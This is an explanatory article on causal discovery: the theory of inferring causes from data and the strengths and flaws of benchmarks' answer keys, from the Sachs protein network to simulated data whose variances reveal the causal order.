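# Causal discovery benchmarks: testing whether models infer causes or only correlations

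## What observations can and cannot show about causes

Causal discovery is the task, studied in statistics and computer science, of working out from data on several variables which of them cause which. Researchers in genetics, neuroscience and climate science use it where experiments would be too expensive, unethical or impossible. A causal discovery benchmark tests how well an algorithm or a language model infers causes from observations, by comparing its answers with a causal graph or set of labels that the benchmark's builders hold to be true. Inferring a cause from a correlation requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe the association, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*.

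*A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015) gives a made-up example of 1,500 prisoners, 500 of whom took part in a rehabilitation programme. Within two years of release, the police had rearrested 20% of the participants and 50% of the others. If prisoners volunteered for the programme, the participants may have been keener to change their lives from the start, which could account for some or all of the gap. If researchers had instead rolled a die to decide who took part and got the same figures, the two groups would be alike in everything but the programme, and the 30-point gap would be its effect.

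### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with everyday medicine. "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" is about association. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is about an intervention. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is counterfactual, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Pearl marks interventions with the operator *do*. P(rearrest | programme) is the rearrest rate among prisoners who chose the programme, while P(rearrest | do(programme)) is the rate if everyone had to attend.

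Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in the half who would have recovered. A trial gives the same recovery rates either way, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug only if the drug does nothing.

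Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every causal system, complete information at one level leaves questions at the levels above it that neither more data nor more computing can settle. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Causal discovery from observations tries to use data about associations to answer questions about interventions, so all its results depend on the assumptions added to the data.

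### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no loops. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, since a newly added variable may turn out to lie between a cause and its effect. For the prisoners, Maathuis and Nandy draw four arrows: motivation → participation, participation → social skills, social skills → rearrest, and motivation → rearrest. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct effect, while its absence rules one out. Since no arrow runs from participation to rearrest, the programme can work only by teaching social skills.

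A structural causal model adds an equation and random noise for each variable. The equation for rearrest, for instance, computes the outcome from motivation, social skills and a noise term. Drawing the noise at random and solving the equations from causes to effects produces one row of data, so benchmark builders use these models to generate data. The equations are assignments that work in only one direction, so a change in social skills changes the chance of rearrest, but a rearrest does not change social skills.

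An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes the causal arrows pointing to it. In the equations, a fixed value replaces the variable's formula, and the other formulas stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, so a cook who sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on. If the cook instead pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, the flame still cooks the meat, but the cook can't infer from it whether the gas is on.

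### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they carry no information about each other once the third is known. Which variables are conditionally independent, and given which others, depends on how the arrows join them. Two arrows can join three variables in three ways.

In a chain, A→B→C, B passes A's effect on to C. A grill's knob determines the height of the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. The knob's position predicts how well the meat cooks, but adds no information for someone who already knows how high the flame was.

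In a fork, A←B→C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, a power cut stops the kitchen clock and thaws the freezer. A stopped clock is therefore evidence that the freezer has thawed, but it adds no information if one already knows whether the power failed.

In a collider, A→B←C, the middle variable is a common effect, and the pattern reverses. The forum post *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* retells Pearl's example of a sprinkler that comes on at random, so knowing whether it is on does not help predict rain. But if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. Knowing the common effect makes two independent causes dependent. Pearl (2013) complains in *Linear Models* that experienced reviewers at reputable journals have rejected papers because they did not believe such a bias could arise.

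### The same structures in numbers

The simplest models in which to check all this are linear and standardised. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and equals a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. The geneticist Sewall Wright found in 1921 that correlations in such a model can be read straight off the graph. For each path between two variables that contains no collider, multiply the coefficients along it, then add up the products. To find what remains of the correlation between A and C when B is held fixed, one computes the partial correlation:

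ρ(A,C | B) = (ρ(A,C) − ρ(A,B) × ρ(B,C)) / √[(1 − ρ(A,B)²) × (1 − ρ(B,C)²)]

In a chain A → B → C where both standardized coefficients are 0.8, A and B correlate at 0.8, as do B and C, and A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation of A and C given B is 0, because its numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. A fork A ← B → C with the same coefficients gives the same correlations and partial correlation, because the path from A to C still runs through B.

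For the collider the coefficients have to be smaller, because two independent causes with weights of 0.8 would give B a variance of at least 1.28. With weights of 0.6, A and C have a correlation of 0, because the collider B blocks the only path between them. Given B, their partial correlation is (0 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.56. It is negative because, for a known value of B, a high A means that C was probably low.

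| Graph | A with B, B with C | A with C | A with C, given B | Variables that move when someone sets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | C |
| A←B→C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | A and C |
| A←B←C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | A |
| A→B←C | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | −0.56 | neither |

The two chains and the fork produce the same correlations. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the correlations fix the whole distribution of the data, so no amount of data could distinguish a chain from the fork. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives the general reason. A chain generates data with probability P(a)P(b|a)P(c|b). Bayes' rule turns P(a)P(b|a) into P(b)P(a|b), which gives the fork's formula. Bayes' rule cannot turn either formula into the collider's, which contains P(b|a,c), the probability of B given both its causes.

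Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form an equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no link between them. Both chains and the fork have the links A–B and B–C and no collider, so they belong to the same class. The collider has the same links but is alone in its class.

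Interventions can distinguish causal graphs that fit the observations equally well. If an experimenter raises A by one unit, the average of C rises by 0.64 in the chain A→B→C. In the fork A←B→C, the same intervention cuts the arrow from B to A, and the average of C does not change. It does not change in the reversed chain A←B←C either, so intervening on A does not distinguish that graph from the fork. Intervening on B distinguishes all three graphs, as the table's last column shows.

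Benchmark builders write each structure-typed question around one known causal structure. A question that reports only the correlations of a chain is faulty if its answer key is "A causes C", even when a chain did produce the numbers. The correct response is to abstain, because the correlations do not settle whether A causes C. A question built on a collider can have a definite answer.

In some cases, however, the full graph is identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions together determine it. This is true for linear equations with *non*-Gaussian noise and for most nonlinear equations with additive noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under such assumptions, the distribution of just two variables can show which causes which. So a table of raw data may contain clues to causal direction that a list of the same variables' independences leaves out.

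### Reading independences off a larger graph

For graphs of any size the rule is d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". Its job is to decide whether a set S of known variables blocks every path between two others. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, state it as follows. S blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

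- some variable on the path that is not a collider belongs to S;
- some collider on the path lies outside S, and so do all its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or indirectly).

If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S.

In the prisoners' graph, two paths connect motivation and social skills. Knowing participation blocks the first, motivation → participation → social skills. The collider at rearrest blocks the second, motivation → rearrest ← social skills, as long as nobody conditions on rearrest. Motivation and social skills are therefore independent given participation. If rearrest is also known, they become dependent again, so an analyst who "controls for everything" would find a link that the graph does not contain. The clause about descendants covers indirect evidence. Wet shoes by the door are evidence about the grass, so conditioning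 on them also makes rain and sprinkler dependent, but more weakly.

### Assumptions

D-separation gives the independences implied by a causal graph. Causal discovery has to infer the graph from the independences, which requires further assumptions. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles, either of which can fail: that correlated variables are causally connected, and that uncorrelated variables are not.

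A correlation can mislead because of a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that causes two measured ones. Equivalence classes grow when we allow for hidden common causes. The pattern that picked out A→B←C also fits a system in which one hidden variable causes A and B, another causes B and C, and there are no arrows among A, B and C. We can then conclude only that B causes neither A nor C.

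Selection misleads in a similar way. If the data include only houses with wet lawns, rain and sprinklers will look related, because selecting those houses conditions on the collider. Measurement error is less well known but causes as much trouble. Suppose an analyst of the 0.8 chain has only a noisy reading of B that correlates with B at 0.9. Pearl's formula for a stand-in variable then gives a remaining correlation between A and C of about 0.25 instead of 0, so the chain appears to have an extra arrow between them.

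Inferring that two variables have no causal connection because they are uncorrelated requires faithfulness, the assumption that no independences in the data result from effects accidentally canceling out. Suppose A raises B (0.8), B raises C (0.5), and A also lowers C directly (−0.4). The effects of A on C cancel out (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0), so A and C are uncorrelated even though A affects C in two ways. Given B, they correlate at about −0.24. This pattern is characteristic of a collider, so a method that assumes faithfulness will report A→B←C, omitting the arrow from A to C and reversing the arrow from B to C.

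In a finite sample, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one, so cancellation is a practical concern even though exact cancellation in a linear model has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that requiring every real dependence to be clearly above zero is restrictive even with three variables. Some mechanisms also violate faithfulness without any fine-tuning of coefficients. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses "exclusive or" relations, such as a record of whether two fair coin tosses differ. Any two of the three variables (the two tosses and the record) are independent, yet the two tosses together determine the record.

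### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns independences into a graph under these assumptions. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on a graph that fits the garden example: rain and sprinkler both cause wet grass, and wet grass causes wet shoes. The algorithm receives four columns of data and does not use their names. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) divides the algorithm into four stages and gives them to language models one at a time on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that states correlations in words.

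To find the skeleton, the algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, six in all. Rain and sprinkler are independent without conditioning on anything, so it removes their link. It then tests the remaining pairs given one other variable. Rain and shoes are independent given grass, as are sprinkler and shoes, so it removes those two links as well. No variable makes grass independent of any of the other three, so three links remain, all meeting at grass. For each link it removes, the algorithm records which variables, if any, it conditioned on to make the pair independent.

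We can find colliders by checking each pair of links that meet at a variable and whose outer ends are not linked. Rain and sprinkler both link to grass, and they were independent without conditioning on grass. This happens only if grass is a collider, so the arrows are rain → grass ← sprinkler. Separating rain from shoes required conditioning on grass, so grass is not a collider between those two.

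**Further orientation.** The link between grass and shoes still has no direction. An arrow from shoes to grass would create a new collider, rain → grass ← shoes, which the previous stage excluded, so the arrow must run from grass to shoes. *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (2024) lists this rule as one of four due to Christopher Meek. Another directs a link if the opposite direction would create a loop. If the independences are correct, the rules find every direction that all graphs in the equivalence class share.

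A causal claim follows from the data only if it is true in every graph that remains in the class. Here only one graph remains, so "rain causes wet shoes" follows. If we delete the sprinkler column and run the algorithm again, rain, grass and shoes form a chain with no collider, and three graphs remain. "Rain causes wet shoes" is true in only one of them. The algorithm needed the sprinkler data to determine the direction of the arrows between rain, grass and shoes, even though the question does not mention the sprinkler.

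A naive skeleton stage would test each pair of variables given every subset of the others, which for 20 variables means 262,144 subsets per pair. PC avoids most of these tests by conditioning only on subsets of a variable's current neighbours. This is enough because if any set separates two variables, the direct causes of one of them also separate them, and those causes are always among its current neighbours. With unlimited data, PC finds the correct class if its assumptions hold.

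With limited data, PC can go badly wrong because its later stages build on earlier errors. Take a weak chain from A to B to C with both coefficients 0.2 and 400 observations. A and C correlate at 0.04, and the usual 5% test treats anything below about 0.1 as zero. PC will usually remove the A–C link before conditioning on B, and if it keeps the other two links, it then wrongly declares B a collider. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes variants, including conservative PC, that change the collider stage to reduce such false directions, and an extension called FCI that allows for hidden common causes and selection. On real data, the original procedure's output can also change with the order of the columns. Maathuis and Nandy ran it with 26 column orders on measurements of 5,361 genes in only 63 yeast organisms. Each skeleton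 had roughly 5,000 links, but only about 2,000 links appeared in almost every run.

### Recovering a graph and estimating an effect

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. Estimating the size of an effect is therefore a different benchmark task from identifying the arrows in the graph.

The size of the effect still depends on the graph, because the graph determines which variables an analyst should hold fixed. The online chapter *Causal inference* reproduces a set of datasets that McGowan and colleagues (2024) built to show this. In each dataset, the exposure and the outcome have a correlation of 0.7, and a simple regression estimates the effect as 1. When the third variable is a common cause, holding it fixed changes the estimate to 0.5, which is correct. When it is a collider, the true effect is 1, and holding it fixed wrongly gives 0.55. When it lies on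 the path from exposure to outcome, the total effect is 1, and holding it fixed reduces the estimate to zero.

If the data identify only an equivalence class, they may be consistent with several effect sizes. IDA, a method Maathuis and Nandy describe, computes one possible effect for each graph in the class. For the 0.8 example, the effect of A on C is 0.64 if the graph is A→B→C, and 0 if it is either the fork or the reversed chain. The estimate should be that list of values, or the range from 0 to 0.64. Because different graphs can imply the same effect, a model can also get the effect right with the wrong graph. For example, a model that mistakes the fork for the reversed chain A←B←C will still answer correctly that changing A does not affect C.

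## Finding an answer key: expert graphs, experiments and built devices

Benchmark builders need a true causal graph to check answers against, but they rarely have one for real variables. Observations can't supply it, because they are usually consistent with several graphs. Experiments can, but it takes a great many. Eleven variables allow 110 possible arrows and about 3 × 10²² loop-free graphs. To show that one of these variables directly causes another, an experimenter has to change the first while holding the other nine fixed. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) point out in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* that this gets harder with every variable added.

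The absence of an arrow is even harder to verify. An answer key with 17 arrows among 11 variables leaves 38 pairs unlinked, and each unlinked pair implies that neither variable directly affects the other. An experiment that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a systematic review, found that researchers still rely on simulated data and a narrow range of real datasets.

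### How a plausible key goes wrong

Countries with more breeding storks have more human births. Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the hidden common cause, since a large country has room for more storks and more people. Nobody would put an arrow from storks to births in an answer key, but if the two columns were proteins with unfamiliar names, an equally wrong arrow would look reasonable.

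Their example of selection is a car mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. A flat battery and a broken starter are unrelated in cars generally, but they are strongly linked in the mechanic's records, because a car with a good battery must have something else wrong with it. Anyone who drew up an answer key from those records, or checked one against them, would be tempted to add a causal arrow between the two faults where none exists.

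One of the field's standard datasets contains an example of measurement error. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, recorded 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. One column is labeled PKA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, but the antibody used for that column detects the phosphate groups on PKA's targets. The column therefore measures an effect of PKA, and its relation to another protein affected by PKA, such as Akt, is a fork: column ← PKA → Akt. The arrow PKA → Akt can be correct for the enzyme even though the column labeled PKA does not cause Akt.

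### Expert consensus: the Sachs proteins

Sachs and colleagues used flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, so each cell gives a row of data. They treated the cells with nine different combinations of chemicals, some of which stimulate the cell generally while others activate or inhibit a particular molecule. The nine data files cover 7,466 cells in all. For comparison, they used what they called the "currently accepted consensus network", which biologists had pieced together from separate experiments over about two decades.

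In *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, Mooij and Heskes (2013) count 18 expected arrows in that consensus. The algorithm that Sachs and colleagues used missed three of them, reversed one and added two outside the consensus, so the network it learned has 17 arrows.

Later papers use different graphs as the correct answer. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a key with 17 arrows, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses one with 20. Adding the three missed arrows to the learned network gives 20. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) builds its key this way and also reverses one arrow.

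An answer key with 17 arrows could be either the learned network or the consensus network with one arrow deleted. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deletes the arrow from PIP3 to PLCg only to keep the graph free of loops, though the real cell may well contain a loop. If the key is the learned network, the benchmark measures how well algorithms agree with another algorithm that was run on the same data. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) warns against treating the learned network as ground truth.

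In *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, Ramsey and Andrews (2018) say the ground truth is "somewhat unclear" and go through the doubtful arrows one by one. They would include Erk → Akt, which is not in the consensus, because Sachs and colleagues confirmed it by experiment. They would keep the link between PKC and PKA but give it no direction. They also add eight low-confidence links without directions. This version of the key seems to reflect the uncertainty in the biology best, but a scorer then has to decide how to score an algorithm that gives a direction to one of these links.

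#### Where the data contradict the key

The accepted direction between the proteins Raf and Mek is Raf → Mek, so an intervention on Mek should not change Raf. But Mooij and Heskes found that Raf had changed sharply in cells treated with a Mek inhibitor. They take this as a sign of feedback, with each protein affecting the other, which a loop-free key cannot represent. Eaton and Murphy had earlier suggested another explanation, that the chemicals act on several molecules at once and not just on their labeled targets.

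Further down the same pathway, the consensus graph has Mek → Erk, but Mooij and Heskes found no dependence between the two in the measurements they plotted. If the consensus is right, the data violate faithfulness, and a method that assumes faithfulness will be marked down for omitting the edge even though the omission fits the data. Mooij and Heskes also found a clear error in the published file, which contains the same 848 readings of Raf and Mek under two different treatments.

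Mooij and Heskes's own loop-free graph resembles the consensus graph less than the 2005 network does, but it fits the data considerably better than the consensus. Some of that improvement is automatic, because they searched for the graph with the best fit, while the consensus was fixed in advance. Even so, a method can score lower on this benchmark by finding a graph that fits the data better.

*Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) tests four of the disputed connections on 1,755 cells. The procedure starts from a graph containing nearly every arrow from both networks, deletes the connection being tested, and trains a generative model on the remaining graph to produce 500 synthetic datasets. It keeps the connection if the two proteins depend on each other more strongly in the real data than in nearly all the synthetic datasets.

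The test did not support two connections from the consensus, PIP3 → Akt and the joint influence of PIP2 and PLCg on PKC. It also did not support PKC → PKA, which comes from the learned network. These failures do not prove that the arrows are absent. Erk → Akt passed this test and three rival ones. Its direction comes from the starting graph, so the test is stronger evidence for a link between Erk and Akt than for the direction of that link. Still, the result agrees with the experiment Sachs and colleagues ran on Erk.

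A few doubtful arrows in an answer key could change how methods rank. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) scored 12 methods against a 17-arrow key by structural Hamming distance, roughly the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to match the key. The best method scored 12, six more scored between 14 and 16, and the worst scored 30. A graph with no arrows would score 17. Changing three arrows in the key can move each method's distance by up to three in either direction, so the gap between two methods can shift by as much as six. The order of the top seven could therefore depend entirely on which key the researchers used.

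### Pairs labelled by common knowledge

Mooij and colleagues avoided disputed biology by limiting the task to deciding which of two variables causes the other. Their benchmark, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, has 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. For each pair, a method gets two columns of numbers. In one pair, the columns are the altitude of weather stations and their mean temperature. Moving a station up a mountain would make its readings colder, but heating the air around it would not move the station, so altitude is the cause.

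The builders set each label by an argument of this kind and published their reasons, so readers can challenge the label on any pair. Most of the arguments need no experiment. The task also assumes no hidden common cause, selection bias or feedback, which Mooij and colleagues say simplifies the problem considerably. Storks and births could not appear as a pair in such a test, because neither causes the other.

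The set also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because several pairs can come from the same scientific problem. Each pair therefore carries a weight, and a method's reported accuracy depends on whether the weights are applied. One of the best methods in the original study assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. It got 63% right (± 10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Mooij and colleagues concluded that they would need more pairs for statistically significant results. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference* (2020) quotes 72% (± 6 points) for the same family of methods and reports a weighted accuracy of 83.2% for its own method.

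Labels based on common knowledge have another weakness when a benchmark tests language models, because a model given the variables' names can answer from the same knowledge without using the numerical data.

### Perturbation experiments on single cells

Gene research can provide far more experimental evidence than the Sachs study had. *CausalBench* (2022), which shares its name with a later test for language models, draws on more than 400,000 samples from experiments in which researchers disturbed genes and then measured the activity of others in single cells. No expert drew a complete graph, so the benchmark checks an algorithm's output against the experiments. If the algorithm reports that gene A affects gene B, disturbing A should change the distribution of B's activity. The benchmark's statistical measures reward finding strong effects and penalise leaving out real ones.

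Experiments replace opinion with evidence that one variable affects another, but that evidence doesn't show whether the effect is direct. In a chain A→B→C, intervening on A also changes C, so an algorithm that wrongly adds a direct arrow A→C will look right on a test that only checks whether C changed. Noise can also hide weak effects, and an intervention aimed at one gene may affect others, as the chemicals in the Sachs study perhaps did.

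On these data, methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only observations, and methods based on causal theory did no better than methods without it. Results on synthetic data had suggested otherwise. The obvious explanation is that the causal methods rest on assumptions that cells violate. The measures may also distinguish causal methods from the others poorly, because a strong association often accompanies a strong effect even when that effect is indirect.

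### Devices and rivers

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, instead started by building the system, in this case a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The wind tunnel has fans, a hatch and barometers, and a computer controls 21 of its 32 variables. The light tunnel has a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and light sensors, and a computer controls 32 of its 41 variables. Experiments run without supervision, and the devices can produce millions of observations a day.

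The answer key comes from the device's design, physical laws and experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes the distribution of later measurements of Y. Gamella and colleagues checked the arrows by setting variables at random. The graph for the light tunnel without its camera has 38 variables and 57 arrows.

Even here, the missing arrows are less certain than the ones in the graph. Gamella and colleagues state that a missing arrow does not rule out an effect, since their experiments may have been too weak to find it. Changes in outside air pressure, a hidden common cause, also affect all the barometers at once, so an algorithm may link two barometers and be marked wrong for reporting a dependence that is in the data.

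The first results were mixed. Gamella and colleagues tried one algorithm on observations of the light tunnel and another on data that included interventions. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the light sensors, but had trouble with the filters, whose effect is nonlinear, and with some small extra lights that matter only when little other light gets through. A third algorithm, made for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, although the data matched the conditions the algorithm was designed for.

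Another of their tests shows why a real device can be useful even when a formula describes it well. Malus's law gives the amount of light that passes through two polarising filters set at a given angle to each other. A program that searches for equations recovered the law every time from simulated data with added noise, but on the tunnel's real readings the formula it returned depended on its random starting point.

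A device also lets researchers create a hidden common cause and know exactly where it is. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) does this in 52 cases on the light tunnel, where the task is to trace a fault to the variable that started it. The methods have data on that variable in one condition. When it is hidden, they must instead name all of the one to seven variables it directly affects. The method that scored 100% in the first condition scored 50 points lower when the variable was hidden.

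Gamella and colleagues could establish an answer key because the systems are small and well understood, but they warn that success on them may not carry over to larger, more complex ones. They recommend the chambers as a sanity check. That seems logical to me, though the check works in only one direction. If an algorithm fails to work out how a lamp affects a light sensor, there is little reason to trust it with a cell.

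*CausalRivers* (2025) contains measurements of river flow from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. Each region has its own answer-key graph, assembled from several sources of information about the stations. The direction of causation is undisputed because water runs downhill, so flow at an upstream station can affect flow at a downstream one but hardly ever the reverse. The benchmark's weak point is that rain over two neighbouring valleys raises both rivers at once, which makes rain a hidden common cause if it is not among the variables. The data also include no interventions, since researchers can't flood a river to test the effect.

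### Findings from economics papers

Economists often estimate causal effects without running an experiment, for example by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off for a benefit. *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned such findings from leading economics and finance journals into 40,379 test items of five types. The best of eight language models got 57.6% right.

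The team has since rebuilt the benchmark. The October 2026 revision of *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) has 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each question describes a study's setting, names a treatment and an outcome, and asks whether the study reported a positive, negative or mixed effect, or none. The best of 19 models reached about 84%. Comparing this score with the earlier one does not measure progress, because the questions changed as well as the models.

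A language model produced the labels by reading each paper three times. The builders kept findings that appeared in at least two readings, and three other models then reviewed these candidates and removed 27.3% of them. Three economics professors checked 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the models' review. The professors judged more than the direction of the effect, so a finding they rejected may still have the right label. But if even half of the rejected 13.4% are mislabeled, small differences between the top models on the benchmark mean little.

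A label can report a study's result correctly and still be a poor statement about causes. "None" means that the study found no statistically significant effect, not that there was none. Models got only about 19% of these cases right. The effect can also change with the setting. Of 415 matched pairs of comparable findings from different studies, 124 had different labels. On those 124, models averaged 56% when they saw only the target study's setting and 44% when they also saw the other study's result. The answer key records effects at particular times and places, so a model that has learned the general rule will sometimes get an answer wrong.

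A more basic worry is that a model may have read the paper. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. On papers from after the models' training data ended, closed models' accuracy fell by 4.7 points and open models' rose by 1. Closed models could identify the source paper about 23% of the time, but identifying it was not robustly associated with answering correctly. Remembering individual papers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, though the tests don't rule out that models learned the same conclusions from textbooks, news reports or related studies. Because the models receive no data, the benchmark measures how well they predict what economists report rather than causal discovery.

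Any fixed answer key carries a similar risk once it is public. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, point out that algorithms for numerical data now also train on large collections of causal systems, and these collections may come to include the published tests. They release half of their generated systems and keep the rest private.

### Evaluating without a key

Some errors show up without an answer key. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, propose running an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs can all be true together. Suppose an algorithm's graph for rain, sprinkler and grass shows rain causing wet grass, but its graph for rain, grass and shoes shows wet grass causing rain. No loop-free graph can contain both relationships, so at least one is wrong.

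Contradictions like this can come from too little data or from a violated assumption, and Faller and colleagues proved that finding them can refute a wrong causal claim. They acknowledge that passing is weaker evidence. An algorithm that makes the same mistake on every subset will also pass. In the earlier case, where A affects C in two ways that cancel out, the PC algorithm wrongly reports A→B←C. When run on A and C alone, it finds no link, which agrees with the wrong graph.

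Predicting new experiments is a stricter test. Researchers hold back the data from some interventions, use the learned graph to predict their effects, and compare the predictions with the data. Gamella and colleagues suggest this use for their chambers, and Mooij and Heskes thought that only further experiments could settle whether their protein graph was better than the consensus. The test doesn't require a complete answer key, but it does require a system that researchers can intervene on, and different graphs may predict the same result.

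The table compares these options, with simulated data added because it is the usual alternative.

| Source of the key | Realism | Certainty of the key | Number of cases | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus (Sachs) | High: living cells | Low: versions differ by several arrows | 1 system, 11 variables, 7,466 cells | Yes, but perhaps not specific |
| Common knowledge (Tübingen pairs) | Real data, only two variables at a time | Fairly high: argued, not tested | 100 pairs from 37 datasets | None |
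| Perturbation experiments (CausalBench) | High: living cells | Medium: shows effects, not direct arrows | Over 400,000 samples | Yes |
| Built devices (Causal Chambers) | Real but simple physics | High for arrows, lower for missing ones | 2 devices, 32 and 41 variables | Yes, on most variables |
| River flow (CausalRivers) | High | High for direction; weather is a hidden cause | 2 graphs, 1,160 stations | None |
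| Published findings (EconCausal) | Real studies, described in words | Medium: depends on the study and on the extraction | 10,490 findings | None for the model to use |
| No key (self-compatibility) | Any real dataset | No key: exposes errors, cannot confirm a graph | As many as there are datasets | Not needed |
| Simulated data | Depends on the simulator | Complete | Unlimited | Any |

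## Simulated data that give the answer away

Simulation supplies the missing correct answers, because whoever writes the simulator knows every causal link. It also lets benchmark builders make thousands of test cases in minutes. But the simulator's settings can leave a pattern in the data that reveals the causal order, so an algorithm can score well without inferring any causes. Such a pattern probably explains much of some well-known algorithms' success on simulated benchmarks.

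### The standard recipe

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, set out the usual way to make a test case:

1. **Draw a graph.** The program draws a random network of links, puts the variables in a random order and points every link from the earlier variable to the later one, so that no loops can arise. Most builders use Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every link is equally likely, or scale-free networks, in which a few variables have very many links.
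2. **Choose the noise.** Each variable gets a noise distribution, often Gaussian, with a standard deviation drawn at random, for example between 0.5 and 2.
3. **Draw the coefficients.** Each arrow gets a random strength, often between 0.5 and 2 in size, and a random sign. Builders leave out values near zero, which would make an arrow almost undetectable.
4. **Generate the data.** The first three steps produce a structural causal model, from which the program generates the table row by row.

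The builder then hides the graph and gives the algorithm only the table.

With this recipe, variance accumulates from causes to effects, even though the random draws for a variable do not depend on its place in the graph. In a chain A→B→C where every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable after A has the variance of the one before it plus 1 from its own noise.

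### How variances reveal the direction

Many algorithms judge a graph by how well each variable can be predicted from its direct causes, and look for the graph with the smallest total squared error. Suppose that the true graph is A→B and that the two variables have correlation ρ. A variable without causes has an error equal to its variance. A variable with one cause has an error of (1 − ρ²) times its variance. The two possible graphs therefore have these errors:

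error of A→B = Var(A) + (1 − ρ²) × Var(B)

error of B→A = Var(B) + (1 − ρ²) × Var(A)

The second minus the first is ρ² × (Var(B) − Var(A)), so the true direction has the smaller error exactly when Var(A) is less than Var(B). Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) derived this result in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* Whichever variable is the cause, the least-squares error is smaller for the arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

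In simulated data, the variable with the larger variance is usually the effect. If B = wA + noise, then Var(B) = w² × Var(A) + the noise variance, which is always greater than Var(A) when w is at least 1 in size. Coefficients drawn between 0.5 and 2 exceed 1 two-thirds of the time, and when they don't, the noise often adds enough variance to make Var(B) larger anyway. With the usual settings, the effect has the larger variance more than 93% of the time if A has no causes.

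Real data offer no such guarantee, because the variance of a measurement depends on its unit. With w = 1 and unit noise, the errors are 2 for A→B and 2.5 for B→A, so the true direction scores better. Converting A from metres to centimetres changes the errors to 10,001 and 5,002, so the wrong direction scores better. Using the same unit for both variables does not always help. Reisach and co-authors give the example of a darts player, whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

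### Varsortability

To measure how far variances give away the causal order, the 2021 paper introduced *varsortability*. It is the share of cause-and-effect pairs, direct or indirect, in which the cause has the smaller variance:

v = Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ→ⱼ₎ inc(Var(Xᵢ), Var(Xⱼ)) / Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ→ⱼ₎ 1

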